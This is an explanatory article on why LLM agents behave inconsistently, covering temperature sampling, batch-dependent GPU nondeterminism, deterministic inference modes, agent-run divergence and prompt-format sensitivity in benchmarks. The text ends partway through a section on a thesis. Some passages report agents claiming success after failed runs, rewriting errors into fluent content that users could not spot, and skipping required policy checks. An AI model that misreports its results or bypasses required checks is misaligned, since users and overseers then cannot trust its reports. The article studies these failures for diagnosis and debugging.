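# Unreliable behaviour in LLM agents: prompt sensitivity, inconsistent tool use and the debugging of multi-agent communication

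## How LLM agents work and where their behaviour can vary

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it stops. Because an agent may edit a file, book a flight or pay out money as well as produce text, its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's. Many of these mistakes happen without an attacker. Rewording a request, or running the same request again, can change what an agent does. When several agents work together, an error in one agent's message may show up many steps later in another agent's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had improved much more.

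### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The developer has given the agent three tools, which are functions it can ask a program to run. `look_up_order` takes an order number and returns the item, price and purchase date. `check_policy` takes a product category and a reason, and returns the rule that applies, which allows refunds within 30 days of purchase for unwanted goods and 60 days for faulty ones. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays the customer. A customer writes that the headphones in order 4417 have gone silent on one side, and asks for a refund. The shop sold them 41 days ago, within the 60-day limit for faulty goods, so the customer should get the refund.

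The case is invented but typical. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) builds a tutorial on agent variability around a similar support agent. When Rabanser and colleagues tested models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

### One turn of the loop

A model can only produce text. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, surrounds it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, every operation runs either in the harness or on the provider's servers.

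A turn begins when the harness assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, for example to check the policy before every refund. Tool schemas give each tool's name, description and parameters. The history of earlier messages, tool calls and results follows, and then the new request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order in OpenAI's coding agent Codex: a system message, the tool definitions and further instructions, notes on file permissions and the working directory, and finally what the user typed. The user's sentence may be a small part of the input. Tool schemas are also prompt text, and the template in Anthropic's *Define tools* places them inside the system prompt. The schema has to include everything that matters about a tool because the model never receives the code behind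 it.

A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a score z for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a support agent, treating each possible next step as if it were a single token:

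| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and escalate the case in about 20, given the same request. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature. Even temperature zero does not eliminate nondeterminism, where the same model produces different outputs for the same input, because sampling is only one of its causes.

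The chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new scores, repeating until the output is complete. The output can be a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an identifier, a tool name and an input. In the headphones example, the name is `look_up_order` and the input is order number 4417. The harness queries the shop's database, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. On the second pass, the model calls `check_policy` with the reason "faulty", which returns the 60-day rule. On the third, it calls `issue_refund`. On the fourth, it writes a message telling the customer that the money is on its way, and the harness ends the loop because this output contains no tool call.

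Each of those four passes started from text that the earlier ones had produced. Hydari and Iqbal expect small differences to grow because one different token can change the rest of a call, a different call returns a different result, and the next pass starts from that result.

By default, the model's output at each pass determines whether a tool is called. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the system prompt can change when the model calls a tool and when it answers directly. Some models let a developer force a particular call, but Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject such a request with an error. They offer a strict mode that guarantees a call fits its schema, but a call to `issue_refund` can fit the schema and still be the wrong call.

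The prompt grows with every pass, but the model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once, is fixed. Bolin explains that Codex therefore compacts a long conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Details lost in compaction can no longer influence what the agent does.

Many agents get their tools from outside suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The harness sends `tools/list` to a server to get the tools' schemas, and later sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, a server may change its tools over time and should list them in a stable order (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Early MCP support in Codex had a bug that listed tools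 in an inconsistent order. Bolin reports that this harmed caching, and so efficiency, but it also meant that the same request could reach the model with different text around it.

Two runs can therefore diverge at many points. (A run is one execution of an agent or multi-agent system on one task, from request to final result.) Hydari and Iqbal group the sources of variation into layers: the sampling of tokens, the servers that compute the scores, the assembly of the context, the harness with its parsers, retries and timeouts, and the tools, since an order database, for example, may have changed since yesterday. Fixing the seed of the random number generator controls the sampling but doesn't prevent changes in the database.

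To find out where two runs diverged, a developer needs their traces, which record each run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and messages in order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls a trace a trajectory and distinguishes four kinds of information at each step: the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action taken and the observation that came back. Hydari and Iqbal would also log the assembled context, retries and guardrail decisions, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where the runs diverged.

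### Several agents on one task

As the work grows, the shop's developer may split the refund agent into a multi-agent system, in which several LLM agents work on one task by exchanging messages or sharing files and memory. A triage agent reads the request and can call `look_up_order`, a policy agent can call `check_policy`, and a payments agent can call `issue_refund`. Each agent runs its own loop with its own system prompt.

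One way to connect several agents is through an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task among the others and collects their results. Another is the handoff, in which one agent transfers a task and its context to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a handoff when a specialist should own the next response, and otherwise a manager that calls specialists as tools. The technical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a handoff is also presented to the model as a tool, named `transfer_to_refund_agent` in the refund example from OpenAI's *Handoffs*. Whether and when a handoff happens can therefore vary like any other tool call.

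Developers choose what information the receiving agent gets. OpenAI's software passes on the entire conversation history by default, but a developer can add a filter that removes parts of it, such as older inputs. A developer can also have the sending agent write a summary and pass on only that.

### Three failures and two distinctions

Prompt sensitivity, which practitioners also call prompt volatility, is a change in behaviour when somebody rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. In the case of order 4417, the agent pays the refund when the customer writes, "Please refund order 4417, the left side has gone silent." It refuses when the customer writes, "I'd like to send back order 4417 for a refund, the left side has gone silent." The facts are the same, but after "send back" the model calls `check_policy` with the reason "unwanted". The tool returns the 30-day rule,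 and the agent refuses because the order is 41 days old.

Now the shop runs the original message twice, unchanged. One run calls all three tools, but the other skips `check_policy` and goes straight from `look_up_order` to `issue_refund`. The customer gets the right amount both times, and an inspection of the account afterwards finds nothing wrong. If the order had been 75 days old, skipping the check could have led to a refund that the policy forbids.

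The three-agent version can mishandle the same 75-day-old order. The triage agent looks it up and summarises it as a refund request for faulty 80-euro headphones, leaving out the purchase date. The policy agent correctly adds that faulty goods can be refunded within 60 days. The payments agent has neither the date it needs to apply this rule nor a tool for finding it. It issues the refund, an error caused by the triage agent's incomplete summary.

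To tell such cases apart, a developer has to distinguish variation under identical input from sensitivity to changed input. Rabanser and colleagues measure the two separately. For consistency, they ran every task five times under the same conditions. For what they call prompt robustness, they generated five paraphrases of each task, with changes like "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". A developer who tries a new wording once and gets a new result has measured neither. If the old wording produced a refund in seven runs out of ten, one refusal after the change is weak evidence that the wording had any effect. The input is identical only if everything that enters the model is the same, including the tool list and any retrieved documents as well as the customer's message.

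Variation in the path an agent takes is also distinct from variation in the outcome. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs under identical conditions agree. Runs can agree in whether they succeed, which actions they take or how much they cost, and an agent may be consistent in one of these respects but not another. An agent that fails every time has perfectly consistent outcomes, so consistency does not show that an agent is right. The usual measure for outcomes is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, its pass^5 is about 59% and its pass@5 is almost 100%.

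Variation in the path is often harmless. The refund agent can consult the policy before or after it looks up the order. Rabanser and colleagues value a fixed path where somebody has to audit the process, but accept that it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. Skipping `check_policy`, however, is harmful even when the payment is correct. Cao and colleagues found procedural violations, including bypassed policy checks that were required, in 27 to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes (summarised in Advani, 2026, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*).

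### Why a failed run often looks normal

An agent can fail silently, as Huo and colleagues point out, whereas a conventional program often throws an exception at the point of failure. This can happen because the harness stops when the model's output contains no further tool call, and the basic loop doesn't check the final message against the database. A run can therefore end with a message announcing a refund that was never made.

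Advani counted how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, by eight models that included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Agents claimed success at the end of 45% of the failed runs in airline tasks, 47% in retail tasks and only 3% in telecom tasks. Advani classified the messages by their phrasing, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. The telecom share may be lower because the simulated user in those tasks can check the state of the system independently, but one such domain is too few to establish the cause.

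Errors inside a run may never reach an operator. The Model Context Protocol specification separates malformed requests from errors in executing a tool, such as an API failure or an invalid date. An execution error comes back as an ordinary tool result with the flag `isError`, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. This is sensible, but the error is then just more text in the context, and what happens next depends on the model's next output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs in which the model rewrote errors as fluent, plausible content for the user. Incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests. The study covers a single system and cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

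An API call can fail without returning an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents responses from 15 real APIs that are well formed and carry an HTTP success code but contain a wrong number. Agents that receive such a response tend to answer with a number anyway.

Unreliable behaviour is harder to notice in long runs. Runs in which an agent repairs a software project often exceed 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues, and a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Running the task again may not help, because the second run can succeed with no change to the system, and the developer still does not know whether the failure came from a defect, sampling or the environment.

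## Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose the refund agent's model is about to name a tool, and two names score almost the same: 2.1 for `check_policy` and 2.0 for `issue_refund`, with everything else far behind. With two candidates, the probabilities from the formula given earlier, called the softmax, depend only on the temperature T and the gap between the scores:

p(`check_policy`) = exp(2.1/T) / [exp(2.1/T) + exp(2.0/T)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.1/T)]

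| Temperature | `check_policy` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At temperature 1, almost half of all runs would skip the policy check at this point. Halving the temperature barely helps.

The software chooses with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting value called the seed. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the options in proportion to their probabilities, then draws a number from that interval. At temperature 1, a number below 0.525 selects `check_policy`, and any other number selects `issue_refund`. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a real tokenizer splits such names into pieces, so the software chooses between the first pieces that differ, here perhaps "check" and "issue".

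Developers can often exclude unlikely tokens before the next token is sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Neither does much when two tools are almost equally likely to be chosen. For example, a top-p of 0.9 would keep both.

At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw, and identical scores would always produce identical text. But on a working server, the scores vary slightly from run to run.

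### Rounding and the other users of the server

Computers store the scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, each 4 is lost to rounding. In the second, the two 4s are added together first and are large enough to survive it. The grouping of the numbers affects the total, so floating-point addition is not associative. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

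The order of additions can change between two runs of the same prompt. The common explanation, which one researcher considers incomplete, is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum in parallel and adds each part as it finishes. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) confirms that additions whose order depends on which processor core finishes first are uncommon when modern models generate text.

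According to He, the cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together to use the GPU more efficiently. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic) split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* traces one such case in the code of an attention kernel, where the batch size determines how many pieces the kernel splits a sum into.

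If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs, but a customer of the refund agent can't control who else is using the model at that moment. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, the other requests can also affect which sub-networks a token uses, according to *DiFR* (2025). Yuan and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses significantly.

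An error in the last digits of a token's score usually doesn't change the output, because the leading token is well ahead, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose `check_policy` scores 2.000 and `issue_refund` scores 1.999, and a different batch raises the second score to 2.001. At temperature zero, the agent switches tools, even though the same change would shift the probabilities at temperature 1 by only about 0.05 percentage points.

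### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from 2025. He set the temperature to zero and let the model write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless. The other differences appeared later in the text.

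He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a given request in the same order regardless of batch size. For matrix multiplication, he used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder because long contexts require splitting the sums. The usual method fixes the number of pieces, so 1,000 cached tokens might become four pieces of 250. He fixed the size instead, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay in place however many tokens the server is processing. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

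Changing the kernels alone removed all the variation, which is strong evidence for He's explanation. The evidence comes from one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is not a reliable estimate of how much outputs vary for other prompts.

Deterministic inference was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, the inference engine vLLM (the software that runs the model) took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs in its normal mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds. He had put little effort into optimising the kernels.

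### Deterministic modes in late 2026

Engineers have since built He's method into the main open-source engines. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that was still in beta in November 2026. The mode runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang, another engine, has a deterministic mode that is off by default.

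The slowdown has shrunk but remains substantial. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that most workloads took 25 to 45% longer in deterministic mode. In tests of up to 50 trials per prompt, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

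On a shared server, one user's need for deterministic output may slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The engine ran the whole batch through the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid slow kernels by padding batches to a constant shape, since most fast kernels give a token the same result at any position in the batch if the shape stays the same.

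The existing deterministic modes also don't cover every source of variation. An engine may process a long prompt in chunks of varying size, or reuse stored results when two prompts begin with the same text, and either can alter the arithmetic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore define determinism for the whole system: every execution with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state must produce scores identical to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM passed every comparison, and SGLang passed with one of two attention kernels. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines failed in every category. In one configuration, vLLM's scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the chunk size changed.

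Those failures are less serious than they look, because Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models and a difference in the last bit of a score often leaves the chosen token unchanged. Developers still have to test the model and configuration they use. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they proved mathematically that it is deterministic under stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it completed a simulated agent workload more slowly than either engine's normal mode. Its guarantee doesn't extend across different kernel configurations, compiler versions or types of hardware.

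### What a seed guarantees

Most agent developers use a provider's model and cannot choose its kernels. Some providers let them set a seed, which makes the random number generator repeat the same draws, but the probabilities that the software compares them with can still change. If a change of batch moves the boundary between `check_policy` and `issue_refund` from 0.5250 to 0.5248, a draw of 0.5249 selects a different tool under the same seed. This is rare for any one token, but more likely to happen at least once in an output of thousands of tokens.

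OpenAI promises only its best effort to return the same result for the same seed and parameters. Its responses include a `system_fingerprint`, a code for the server configuration, which OpenAI may update a few times a year. OpenAI says outputs will mostly be identical if the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match. Microsoft offers the same two controls but describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when everything matches. It adds that longer outputs are generally less deterministic, which is a problem for agents because they tend to produce long outputs.

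These controls are becoming less common. In the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company has deprecated the seed in its Chat Completions interface and omitted it from the newer Responses interface. Anthropic has been withdrawing the temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets it. Even where developers can set the temperature to 0.0, results still vary somewhat, according to *Method*, a reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library.

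A seed is more useful to a developer who runs an open-weight model. SGLang accepts a seed with each request, and in deterministic mode the same input and seed give the same response even at temperatures above zero. To achieve this, LMSYS had to replace the standard sampling function, whose draws could change with the batch. The new function computes its random numbers from the seed and the input.

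### How an agent amplifies a small difference

A chatbot may answer a question with "Queens, New York" in one run and "New York City" in another, but when an agent's output varies, the agent may take a different action. If it writes `check_policy`, its next pass starts from the 60-day rule. If it writes `issue_refund` instead, the next pass starts from a confirmation that the money has gone out, and no later choice of token can reverse the payment.

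*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traced this process in 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in software projects. The study used three open-weight models, now well behind the leading ones, and repeated each set-up ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature each model's makers suggest.

In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the web framework Django easier to loop over. Its reasoning was the same for 93 tokens and diverged at token 94. One run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", then guessed a file path and searched only that file. It put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. The other run continued "Let me check the Django source code" and searched the whole directory. It read more of the surrounding code, found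 the right place and passed the tests.

Temperature zero delayed the split between runs but didn't prevent it. For the model DeepSWE-preview in a simple harness, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in runs of thousands of tokens. The success rates of repeated evaluations varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the suggested temperatures. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks at temperature zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at temperature 1. Devstral-2, a stronger model, did about equally well at both of its temperature settings.

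Agents in other fields also tend to diverge early. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compared repeated runs of clinical agents at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, the median point of divergence was the first action.

Longer runs are more likely to diverge. If each pass independently had a 1% chance of a switch that mattered, a refund handled in four passes would go differently about 4% of the time, and a 40-pass coding run about 33% of the time. Real passes are not independent, and many differences have no lasting effect, as when two runs phrase their reasoning differently and then make the same call. How often agents' actions and results actually differ therefore has to be measured, which a later section covers.

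### Variation from outside the model

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave its agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so that any variation had to come from the model. In real use, the tools' outputs can also change. A search tool, for example, may return a page that somebody has edited since the last run.

Some of this variation is correct. Under a 60-day refund limit, an agent should grant a customer's request for a refund of faulty headphones on day 60 but refuse if the same message arrives a day later.

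Variation caused by timeouts is harder to justify. Suppose the harness waits ten seconds for `look_up_order`, which normally takes two. If the database is busy and takes eleven, the model receives an error instead of the purchase date. It may then try again, ask the customer for the order number or hand the case to a person. Retrying is riskier when the tool changes something. If `issue_refund` completes the payment but its confirmation arrives too late, a second call could pay the customer twice, unless the payment system detects the duplicate.

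In a multi-agent system, the output can also vary with the order in which agents finish. An orchestrator might have one agent look up the customer's order while another finds the policy, and add each answer to its context as it arrives. If the policy agent finishes first on Monday and second on Tuesday, the orchestrator's model receives the same two answers in a different order. That makes the prompt different, even though the customer and both agents wrote the same words. The developer can easily prevent this by having the harness wait for both answers and insert them in a fixed order.

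Compaction can also add variation, because two runs may keep different details of a long conversation. Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that never shorten the context, so their results don't include this effect.

A deterministic engine can't correct these differences, because they change the input before it reaches the model. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or recording the outside world when testing whether a run is reproducible, which is the basis of replay.

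### What determinism would not cure

The definition by Qin and colleagues compares only executions with the same prompt, and it doesn't require the output to be right. An engine that gave every possible token a score of zero and always chose token number zero would satisfy it. Similarly, if an agent on a deterministic engine read "I'd like to send back order 4417" as a return of unwanted goods, it would refuse the refund every time the developer repeated the test. With sampling switched on, the agent might pay the refund in a few of the repeats, which would alert the developer that the decision was close.

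Even a deterministic agent can change its output sharply when the prompt changes slightly. Adding a comma to the customer's message changes the token sequence and may shift the model's scores by much more than a rounding error. Suppose `check_policy` leads by 0.001 without the comma and `issue_refund` leads by 0.1 with it. At temperature zero, a deterministic agent will always check the policy when the comma is missing and always skip the check when it is present.

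## How wording and formatting change model answers

Researchers first measured prompt sensitivity in tests without tools or an agent loop. In these tests, the model receives one question, often multiple-choice, and writes one answer, which a program grades. Many of the prompts are few-shot, meaning they show the model a few solved examples before the real question.

### The best and worst formats

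Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on formatting that carries no meaning. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields and descriptors in the same order, even if they differ in capitals, separators, spacing or the numbering of options, for example (A) or [A]. "Passage: … Answer: …" is therefore equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Reply: …", because new words might change the meaning.

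The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst:

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ)

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers. The team's program, FormatSpread, avoids most of them by using Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracies that fit the results. In each round, it draws one accuracy at random from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions. Poor formats soon stop having the highest draw, so most questions go to the better ones. Half the answers are used to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 answers, this search came within one percentage point of the true spread, compared with four points when the same number of answers was divided evenly among the formats.

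The tests covered 53 tasks and used models that are now outdated, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. On LLaMA-2-13B, equivalent formats differed by up to 76 points, a figure that later papers often repeat. A search through 320 formats found a gap of 87.6 points on LLaMA-2-70B. Typical gaps were much smaller. The median across all tasks in that search was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The two models were graded differently. For LLaMA-2, the researchers checked which permitted answer had the highest probability. OpenAI's interface didn't reveal those probabilities, so for GPT-3.5 they checked whether the text began with the right answer. That method gave larger gaps on the other models, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller median.

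In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. When the prompt had a colon after "passage" and "answer", the model got 4.3% right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Replacing each colon with a space raised its accuracy to 82.6%.

The effects of formatting changes were hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would by chance. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. They still considered it reasonable for a developer to choose one format that works and keep it.

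### Paraphrases and separators

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each task instruction and removed the bad paraphrases by hand, which left about 200 per task. They collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks.

The paraphrases changed which model ranked highest. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. In 15 of 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. The researchers tried each paraphrase on only 100 questions, which makes single comparisons noisy, but the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks.

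Changing a single character in a prompt can change a model's test score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, trying 30 options that included the line break, the comma and the hash sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still had a gap of 16 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gaps were only 2 to 10 points. GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

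### Flaw or artifact?

A low score can mean that the model gave a wrong answer or that the grading program marked a correct answer as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the reported sensitivity comes from grading.

They criticise two common scoring methods. The first uses fixed rules to compare the model's text with a reference answer, and may give "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference is "50 years". The second, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the highest as its choice, without using a written answer. One template in the study requires a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". The natural next token is then "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point can be a poor guide to the answer the model would go on to give.

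Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They graded the replies by the usual methods and then again with an LLM judge, a language model that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched.

For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring gave accuracies between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is mathematically impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

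Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The correlation is 1 when both templates produce the same ranking of models and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check by human graders.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual grading | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
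|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the usual grading was as stable as the judge because its rules simplify mathematical expressions before comparing them. Good rules can therefore produce stable scores too. Better training of recent models does not explain the result, because the judge also reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 when Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat.

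This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated how much average accuracy depends on the prompt. Sclar and colleagues used probabilities to grade LLaMA-2, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. GPT-4o's gap of 46 points is also doubtful. Su and colleagues had to extract its answers with a different text pattern after the standard one failed to read them correctly. GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators. It scored lower only with "?", ":" and "!", where it may have phrased its answers in a way that the pattern missed.

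The judge didn't remove all the instability, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation among the four open models was only 0.50. It rose to 0.90 with the three proprietary models included, probably because they are much stronger and stay ahead under any template.

Rigid grading also resembles conditions in an agent, where a program often has to read the model's output. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for a diagnosis under the key "answer". After the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis but put it under the key "My answer is". A program looking for "answer" would find nothing, though an LLM judge would accept the response.

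### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose the online shop tries three wordings of its agent's instructions on four refund cases:

| Case | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |

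The wording determines whether customers 2, 3 and 4 are treated correctly, but a developer who looks only at accuracy will miss this because the spread is zero. If the shop uses wording B, customer 3 gets the wrong decision, and a correct decision for another customer doesn't make up for that.

In the human check by Hua and colleagues, three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini on the others. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template, which Hua and colleagues read as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. The other 80 of the 300 questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, including 24 of the 50 from GPQA Diamond. The 73% also includes questions that the model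 got wrong under every template.

Wording may not have caused all 80. On MATH, the researchers changed the solved examples along with the template, and on NarrativeQA the graders disagreed with each other fairly often. Nondeterminism may account for others, but the study doesn't report how often an unchanged prompt led to a different verdict.

These changes are compatible with the very stable averages. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 140 answers each have an independent 50% chance of being right under each new template and the rest never change. The number of right answers would have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6, or 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation measured with the judge was close to this for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where 14% of the sampled questions changed at least once.

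Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures how much the averages hide. The global span is the difference in average accuracy between the best and worst wording. The local span is the difference between the best and worst score on each question, averaged over all questions. Sadrieh combines them in an interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

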